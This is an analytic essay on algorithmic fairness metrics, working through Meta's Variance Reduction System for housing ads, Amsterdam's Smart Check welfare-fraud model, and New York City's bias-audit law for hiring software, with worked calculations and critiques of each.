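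In a society without a history of racial discrimination, Black and white Americans might well be approved for loans at equal rates because they would have similar wealth and incomes. A bank that imposes equal approval rates today does not give them similar wealth. In the worst case in Liu's model, equal approval rates move Black borrowers further from financial equality because more of them default.

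The same gap in approval rates could have different causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If the bank's data leave out rent payments that would show some Black applicants to be reliable, the bank can collect those records. If its loan officers discourage Black customers from applying, it can discipline them. If applicants have little wealth because earlier generations could not buy homes in most neighbourhoods, neither step will be enough, and a government grant towards a deposit might do more than a larger loan.

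Unlike most researchers, Fazelpour and Lipton take the incompatibility theorems to illustrate that one decision-maker, acting alone, cannot make an unjust society resemble a just one in every respect. This is a good reason not to expect a bank to repair the effects of segregation through its approval threshold. But the bank should still check its own data and staff, and a difference in approval rates can show where to start.

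### What Meta agreed to change

Unlike Liu's imaginary bank, Meta had to satisfy a fairness metric in a system that millions of people use. Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, and Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated in housing by relying partly on traits such as race and sex. A 2019 settlement had already required Meta to change how it handled housing ads, but researchers still found demographic bias in one of its tools after those changes.

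The court approved a new settlement within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also stopped using that tool for housing ads and agreed not to let housing advertisers target people by traits the act protects. Meta's most ambitious commitment was to build new software, the Variance Reduction System, which began operating on housing ads in January 2023.

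Meta holds an automated auction each time it can show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it ranks the competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Differences in these predictions can skew an ad's audience even if the advertiser doesn't intend it. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the software predicts that 2 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men will click. The ad's total value is 0.25 for women and 0.15 for men. If a rival ad has a total value of 0.20 for everyone, only women see the housing ad.

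The Variance Reduction System periodically measures who has seen an ad, then raises or lowers the ad's bids by a multiplier to correct any imbalance. In the example, multiplying the bid for men by 1.6 raises the ad's value for them to 0.21, so men see it too. Multiplying the bid for women by 0.7 also removes the imbalance, but it lowers the ad's value for women to 0.19, so nobody sees it. A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid each time, using a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the audience. It does not receive the person's race or sex directly.

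### The targets and the reported results

The settlement's metric, which it calls variance, is a version of demographic parity. It compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of the eligible audience − share of the ad's actual views|

The shares count impressions rather than people, and an impression is one appearance of an ad to someone. A group's share of the eligible audience is its share of all ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the audience received over the previous 30 days. If women account for 50 per cent of those impressions but 62 per cent of the housing ad's, the variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12 per cent. To remove it, Meta would have to move 12 per cent of the ad's impressions from women to men. Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames and postal areas.

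Meta had to keep the variance below 10 per cent for a fixed share of housing ads, and below 5 per cent for a smaller share. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance | Required share of ads | Reported share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
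| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four of the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse did not run test ads. Guidehouse also received no information about costs.

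Guidehouse noted that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Meta used a threshold of 50 per cent, which Guidehouse considered reasonable. A system can therefore look balanced by estimated race but be less balanced by actual race.

### Ways to meet the target without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues examined the terms of the settlement and found several ways for Meta to comply without improving anyone's opportunities. For example, the metric counts impressions rather than people. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, and the variance would be zero.

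The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it appears 1,000 times or a million. At least 81 per cent of the larger housing ads must have a racial variance below 10 per cent, so Meta could meet the target while exempting the 19 per cent with the most impressions. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19 per cent of those ads accounted for 78.9 per cent of the impressions. The estimate assumes that spending on housing ads is similarly concentrated, and it is not evidence that Meta exempted its largest ads. Separate targets for small and large advertisers would remove the loophole.

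The terms also do not forbid levelling down. Meta could comply by showing housing ads less often to the group that sees them most, without showing them more often to anyone else. In an earlier simulation, Baumann and colleagues found that fairness rules for advertising carry this risk unless they also prevent total impressions from falling.

### What happened in tests with paired ads

Imana and colleagues then bought ads to test the system in practice. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and was aimed at a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. With six ads, separate tests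 for race and sex, and three repetitions, they made 36 comparisons.

The system reduced racial skew. Without it, the variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests of race. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in every test and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

This result is slightly circular. Imana and colleagues could not see how Meta calculated the eligible audience, so they estimated its composition by averaging the audiences that the system produced, and ads run with the system will tend to be close to their own average. But another check supports the estimate. Meta's software could match a larger share of the white voters on the lists to accounts than of the Black voters, and the matched audience was about 43 per cent Black, close to the 42 per cent average for the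 system's audiences.

However, ads with the system switched on reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. An advertiser whose budget would have reached 10,000 people would therefore reach about 9,000.

Without the system, more Black users and women saw the hair product ad. In four of the ad's six tests, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, so even the group that had seen the ad less often did not benefit. In another test, the number reached fell substantially in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. These experiments are small, and the two versions of each ad competed against different advertisers because they went to different audiences. Still, costs rose in most of the 36 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

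Meta's system also weakens the incentive to improve that Hardt and colleagues expected from a fairness constraint. Advertisers pay the additional cost, but Meta doesn't tell them how much it is, so they cannot easily press the company to reduce it. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could bear some of the cost by changing how it sets prices, and that a future settlement could require the system not to reduce an ad's impressions.

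Showing a housing ad to fewer people can help a disadvantaged group, because only one household can rent a particular flat. Suppose an ad reaches 800 white and 200 Black users, and the platform then cuts the white audience to 450. No more Black users see the ad than before, but they now make up 31 per cent of the audience instead of 20 per cent, so the flat is more likely to go to one of them. Levelling down in this way helps only when people compete for something scarce. If a lender can offer mortgages to everyone who qualifies, a smaller audience just means that fewer people hear about them.

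### An alternative that reached more people

To test whether the higher cost was avoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler design. They split the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They repeated this 36 times with the same six ads. In the great majority of comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men for the same money.

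Advertisers can also understand this method because they can see how much each group's campaign costs, whereas Meta's adjustments to bids are invisible to them. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of viewers, because some groups cost more to reach. Dividing a budget among many combinations of race, sex and other traits would also soon become impractical. Most advertisers do not know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the money for them, using the same estimates of race that its current system uses. An openly race-based budget might also face legal objections, even if its purpose is to prevent discrimination.

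The divided budget is mainly useful as a comparison, and Imana and colleagues do not present it as a finished solution. If such a simple method can reach more people in every group, the losses under Meta's system come from how Meta built it and are not an unavoidable consequence of fairness.

### How the parties judge the system, and what happens after 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, published in January 2023, that it had concluded the system would "substantially reduce the variances" between eligible and actual audiences. One of its prosecutors said the settlement set "a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning". These were predictions, made before the first compliance report came out the following June. The later reports and the paired ads suggest that the prediction about variance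 was right.

Meta described its aim in similar terms. In a statement quoted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*, Roy Austin, then its vice president of civil rights, said the system would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads". Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that the settlement showed eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

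All of these judgements concern who sees the ads. A more direct measure of the harm would be whether Black families and other legally protected groups find homes more easily. The compliance reports do not measure that, and neither do the paired ads, which were not for housing. An evaluation could follow a sample of real housing ads and record who enquires, who views the property and who moves in.

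The settlement at least gave Meta a strong reason to reduce the skew, which it apparently lacked when it chose to extend the system to employment and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled the same ad as employment or credit, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent it reached with no label. With the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit set for housing ads. One ad shown to three audiences is limited evidence, but the difference is large.

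Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. The settlement published by the U.S. Department of Justice binds Meta during this initial term and any extension. It is unclear whether the court extended the term or whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads. If the term ended on schedule, the settlement no longer sets binding targets for housing ads either, and an outside researcher could repeat the paired tests to see whether the racial skew has returned.

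## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to prevent discrimination before it put a model into use, whereas Meta built its advertising system because the US government had sued the company. In 2019 the department began developing Smart Check, a machine learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city picked a fairness metric, adjusted the model until certain groups came out nearly equal on that metric, and tested the model on real applicants in 2023. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its confidential data, so outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail.

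### The benefits scandals behind the project

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation for MIT Technology Review, the authorities had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. Critics objected that it considered parents' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the algorithm's role remains unclear.

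In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the law behind the system did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. Equal error rates across groups would not have corrected that imbalance in the law.

The closest precedent for Smart Check was in Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021, the city scored all its welfare recipients with a model and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it by changing one trait at a time, for example by scoring the same records once with everybody listed as a man and once as a woman. Women,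 parents, young people and people with poor Dutch tended to receive higher scores. The model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection, by Rotterdam's own evaluation. Its programmers had written a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam later said it had suspended the model because similar checks revealed bias that it could not remove.

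Amsterdam had used an older scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the scorecard software over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Investigations can delay money that applicants urgently need, and more than half find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who used to investigate fraud for the city, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

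Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

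A high score did not automatically lead to rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes three human steps. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that lets staff see how each input affects a score. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, though they knew the remaining inputs could still correlate with those traits. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

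### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city worried most about investigating people who had done nothing wrong, so it chose a metric that counts them. When false positive shares are equal, needless investigations burden each group in proportion to its size. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city considered the false discovery rate but rejected it because officials thought it concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

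The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate. To calculate the rate, an analyst must know how many people in a group did not need investigating, including those nobody checked. Fraud records usually cover only people whom officials checked, as Hilde Weerts (2026), a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. For the false positive share, the city needed only the size of each group and the number of its members whom the model had wrongly flagged.

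### How the first model could look biased against either group

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows of this table for the first version of Smart Check. The last two follow from them.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
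| Implied base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Implied true positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrongly flagged people, but divide them by different totals. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the share of the group that did not need investigating:

false positive share / false positive rate = 1 − base rate

For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53.0 per cent, so the base rate is 47.0 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3 per cent, so the base rate is 59.7 per cent. Subtracting the wrong flags from all flags shows that the model correctly flagged 20.88 per cent of Dutch applicants and 35.36 per cent of non-Dutch ones. Dividing those figures by the base rates gives the true positive rates.

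For every 1,000 people in each group, the model wrongly flagged 137 Dutch applicants and 177 non-Dutch ones, so its mistakes affected more of the non-Dutch group. But it correctly flagged 209 Dutch and 354 non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants had 29 per cent more wrong flags and 69 per cent more correct ones, so a flag was more likely to be correct for them. The model was therefore biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

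The false positive rate was 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, and the difference in base rates accounts for much of that gap. In the identity from the first section, non-Dutch applicants' higher odds of being investigation-worthy multiply the ratio by 1.67. Their higher true positive rate multiplies it by another 1.33, and the greater reliability of their flags multiplies it by 0.76.

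These figures also show that equalising the city's metric would not have equalised the risk of a flag for applicants with nothing to investigate. Suppose the developers had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 per cent, matching the Dutch one, without any change in the base rates. The non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 13.70/40.3, or 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have remained almost a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

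Neither base rate can describe Amsterdam's applicants as a whole, because caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of them. Both rates resemble the one in the training data, which covered people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were investigation-worthy.

The city also ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reviewed the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

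The developers then measured the bias of the caseworkers the model would replace, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In the city's first results, the model was more biased overall against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the training data

To save the project, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique known as reweighting. In its standard form, each combination of group and label receives this weight:

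weight = number of cases expected if the label were unrelated to the group / actual number of cases

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people with a Western nationality and 1,000 with a non-Western one, and past investigators labelled 400 of the first group and 600 of the second as worth investigating. If the label were unrelated to nationality, they would have labelled 500 people in each group that way.

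| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |

After weighting, both groups appear to have a base rate of 50 per cent, so the model is less likely to learn to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of a faulty application. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit that includes this method, applies it to income data in which the share of women with high incomes is about 20 percentage points lower than that of men. Reweighting brings this gap close to zero in the training data.

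Amsterdam's developers adjusted the weights in the same directions, but only for Western and non-Western nationality. The standard method equalises the labels in the training data, which is a form of demographic parity. It does not directly equalise the finished model's false positive share, so the developers could only find out by testing whether it would have that effect.

In testing, people with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. The model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city told residents through the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

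The improvement was limited. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially and that the bias against men remained. The first model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that difference. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its algorithms for nearly two years, warned officials that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background overall while the model still discriminated against, for example, women with a migration background. If the developers corrected that, the model might still treat those in certain postcodes unfairly. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

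### The 2023 pilot

Accounts of the pilot give different dates, partly because some describe plans. The city first planned to start in March 2023, then announced a pilot from April to July in the Algorithm Register. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained results from the city, says that Smart Check scored incoming applications from June to August. These are the most credible dates for the pilot, and they fit the end date of September 2023 in the register. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024, but this contradicts Lighthouse's detailed account and is probably a mistake.

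The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time its flags could lead to investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to be correct. The bias had also changed direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases.

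It is less clear how well anyone could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old process, which made a direct comparison impossible. The plan in the register may explain the difference, because it had employees review applications only after the model had flagged them. If so, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers is based on their earlier record, not on their independent judgement of the same applications.

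### What may have gone wrong

The mix of cases in the training data probably explains much of the rise in investigations. Suppose 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants need investigating, and the model has the true and false positive rates implied for Dutch applicants in the first version. It would correctly flag 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, and the model would flag almost four times as many people as caseworkers did. The real results should have been better, because an ordinary application is probably easier to clear than one that has already aroused suspicion. But a threshold that suited the training data was still likely to be too low for the general population. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same conclusion and considers the problem easy to correct by raising the threshold.

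A low threshold alone doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected. It lowered the scores of people who resembled non-Western cases in past investigations by an amount suited to those investigations. If the difference between nationalities was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same correction would have pushed similar applicants' scores too low. The caseworkers' record showed no bias against non-Dutch applicants to begin with, which is consistent with this explanation.

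The labels were another weakness. The city admitted that deciding whether a case was worth investigating involved subjective judgement, and Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce historical biases. Even modest errors could change which group seemed disadvantaged. If investigators had mislabelled one in ten of the non-Dutch people whom the first model appeared to flag correctly, the true false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 40.0 per cent instead of 33.3 per cent. The Dutch rate was 39.6 per cent, so the apparent bias against Dutch applicants would have disappeared.

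Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six. If the rates were 20 per cent for men and 24.4 per cent for women, a difference at least as large as that one would occur only about one time in 30. Three months of applications may therefore have been too few to show how biased the model was, even though they were enough to show that it was not reducing investigations.

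### Whether the trade-off was unavoidable

Lighthouse Reports compares the developers' task to whack-a-mole. It says that, when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate is "mathematically guaranteed" to increase bias in the false discovery rate, demographic parity or both.

The incompatibility theorems prove something weaker. They rule out closing certain gaps completely at the same time, but not narrowing them all. For example, suppose better data had halved the first model's false positives and false negatives in both groups:

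| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With half as many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

The base rates are still 47.0 and 59.7 per cent and the model still makes mistakes, yet every gap is smaller.

Lighthouse's description fits better when developers have no new information and can only shift errors between groups. Amsterdam was in roughly that position when it reweighted the same 3,400 cases, and the gap in false discovery rates did grow. But it grew because of the remedy the city chose. A city that believes the stronger claim may give up on improvements that would help both groups.

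### Objections to the project itself

Some critics had objections that no version of the metric could have resolved. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to remove age. In March 2022, however, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score about 970 honest people in every 1,000 to find 30 dishonest ones, however evenly it spread the mistakes.

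The city continued without the council's support. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. This is true of the early changes, but the description leaves out that the council wanted the project stopped. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lag behind living costs and the constant demand for paperwork.

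De Zwart thought the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI while pursuing "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on citizens' past behaviour to judge what they will do in future. This objection applies less to Smart Check than to bail decisions, because Smart Check was meant to find errors in applications already submitted. More practically, he suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an unnecessary investigation. Like Narayanan, he considers how the institution uses the model's output as well as the model's statistics.

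Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, raised the question of cost. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. One of her colleagues suggested the city could have hired more people to talk to residents.

### The return to caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the pilot was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

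Their argument is a good reason to keep measuring caseworkers, but it only weakly supports having kept Smart Check as it was. The model showed the same two biases in the pilot and flagged more people, so returning to the old process at least meant fewer investigations. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. A higher threshold might well have reduced flags, but any further mistakes during that year would have harmed real applicants. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said that her council had always said so.

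The published results give the number of people the model wrongly flagged. They do not show how long those people waited for money, or how many were visited at home by investigators. The city could have recorded these outcomes for people wrongly flagged by the model and by caseworkers, to compare the harm each caused.

### Weerts's argument about causes

Like Fazelpour and Lipton, Weerts objects that methods for making a model satisfy a fairness metric usually ignore why the groups differ. She concludes that these methods do not effectively prevent discrimination. None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used them.

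Her approach starts with the cause. The first Smart Check model's results have at least three possible explanations, each with its own remedy. The 15 inputs might have predicted errors less well for some groups, in which case the city needed better data. Investigators might have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, so that the city needed new labels from better-trained staff. Or non-Dutch applicants might really have made more mistakes, perhaps because they had to fill in forms in a second language. Clearer forms and help filling them in could then have prevented both the mistakes and the investigations. Reweighting would have changed the model in the same way in all three cases.

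One of Weerts's interviewees described a remedy of this last kind. Officials had been checking some groups more often because their members did not supply the right information or did not know they owed a payment. Telling these people what to do could remove the reason for the checks.

Weerts also explains why a fairness metric alone cannot establish whether a selection method is lawful under Dutch law. Being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. If a method puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the organisation must show that the method serves a legitimate aim, that it works, and that the aim could not be achieved with less harm. A method that disadvantages a group and does not work is unlawful discrimination. By that standard, Smart Check's failure to improve on caseworkers mattered as much as the gap in its false positives between groups.

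Weerts stresses, however, that a dataset cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from faulty labels or from existing inequality. Checking randomly chosen applications would help, but if 3 per cent are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30 fraudulent cases, and the organisation would have to investigate about 970 honest people to find them.

In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts says that she partly agrees with Amnesty International's call for the government to stop using such models, but that careful use should be possible in some cases. She adds that doing it properly is so expensive that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

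### Policy since the pilot

Amsterdam has not tried again, and in 2025 Bodaar told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times. It has not turned against algorithms in general. In an October 2023 letter, it acknowledged the risk of bias but opposed a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). In a later policy document, the city announced that it would distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unintentional mistakes in its enforcement. This could help people flagged by any screening method, because honest mistakes would have milder consequences. A city spokesperson said that national law limits how lenient municipalities can be, because it obliges them to punish.

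National policy has moved towards the critics' position. In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism examined how the government uses data to profile citizens. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission told the government to stop this profiling and repeated the advice in its final report a month later. The commission recommends checking people at random or checking everyone.

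The commission's main example was DUO, the agency that pays student grants, which had used an algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from home. Human selection made matters worse, with staff picking students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin, according to Weerts. The government apologised, refunded fines and paid compensation.

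Random checks would give every group the same chance of selection, but honest people would still be checked. If Amsterdam checked 70 of every 1,000 applicants at random, and 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, it would expect to find about two fraudulent applications and check 68 people needlessly. That may be acceptable if a check means looking at a document, but much less so if it means a home visit. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but was far more intrusive for most of them than a flag from Smart Check would have been.

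DUO is developing a new profiling system, and the education minister has promised an independent review before it starts. Nearly thirty organisations, including government bodies, universities and campaign groups, have written a voluntary technical agreement on profiling algorithms, with Weerts among the contributors. The State Commission says any agency that still wants to profile people should first show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and then test for discriminatory effects. Amsterdam tested carefully for such effects, but it had built the model and prepared the pilot before its elected council debated whether to profile applicants at all.

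## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Amsterdam's officials chose to measure their model's bias, but New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits use a single fairness metric, the impact ratio, and the law sets no minimum score.

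### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) describes a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer hires the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website, and tells candidates that it will use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this notice must also list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

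The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under it. Most employers lease their tools from software companies, but the law places no duties on those companies, because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two firms use the same software to score résumés. One bases 40 per cent of its decision on the score, 30 per cent on experience and 30 per cent on a written test, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score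 33 per cent, experience 34 per cent and the test 33 per cent, so it does not need one, even though it might reject exactly the same people.

### The impact ratio and a tool that chooses at random

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest one. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes this result still complies.

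A tool can get an almost perfect ratio by selecting candidates at random. If it passed each of 10,000 men and 10,000 women with a probability of 35 per cent, about 3,500 of each would pass, and the ratio would almost always be above 0.95. If 2,000 of the women could do the job well, the tool would reject about 1,300 of them, along with the same share of the capable men. Chance affects the ratio more in a small audit. With 100 men and 100 women, the random tool would get a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, so the 0.75 in the first example is only weak evidence of bias.

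The city had a practical reason to choose this metric. Employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor usually cannot calculate error rates, but anyone with a list of decisions can calculate selection rates. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, accept this reasoning but call the metric "limited and misleading" on its own. They note that equal selection rates do not confirm that a tool judges qualifications accurately. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells both audits under the law and a more extensive service, so they have a commercial interest in broader audits, but the example of the random tool shows that their criticism is correct.

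### Tools that give scores

Many tools score candidates, for example from 0 to 100, and the employer decides whom to take forward. In its first draft of the rules, the department told auditors to compare the groups' average scores. It then changed the rules so that auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

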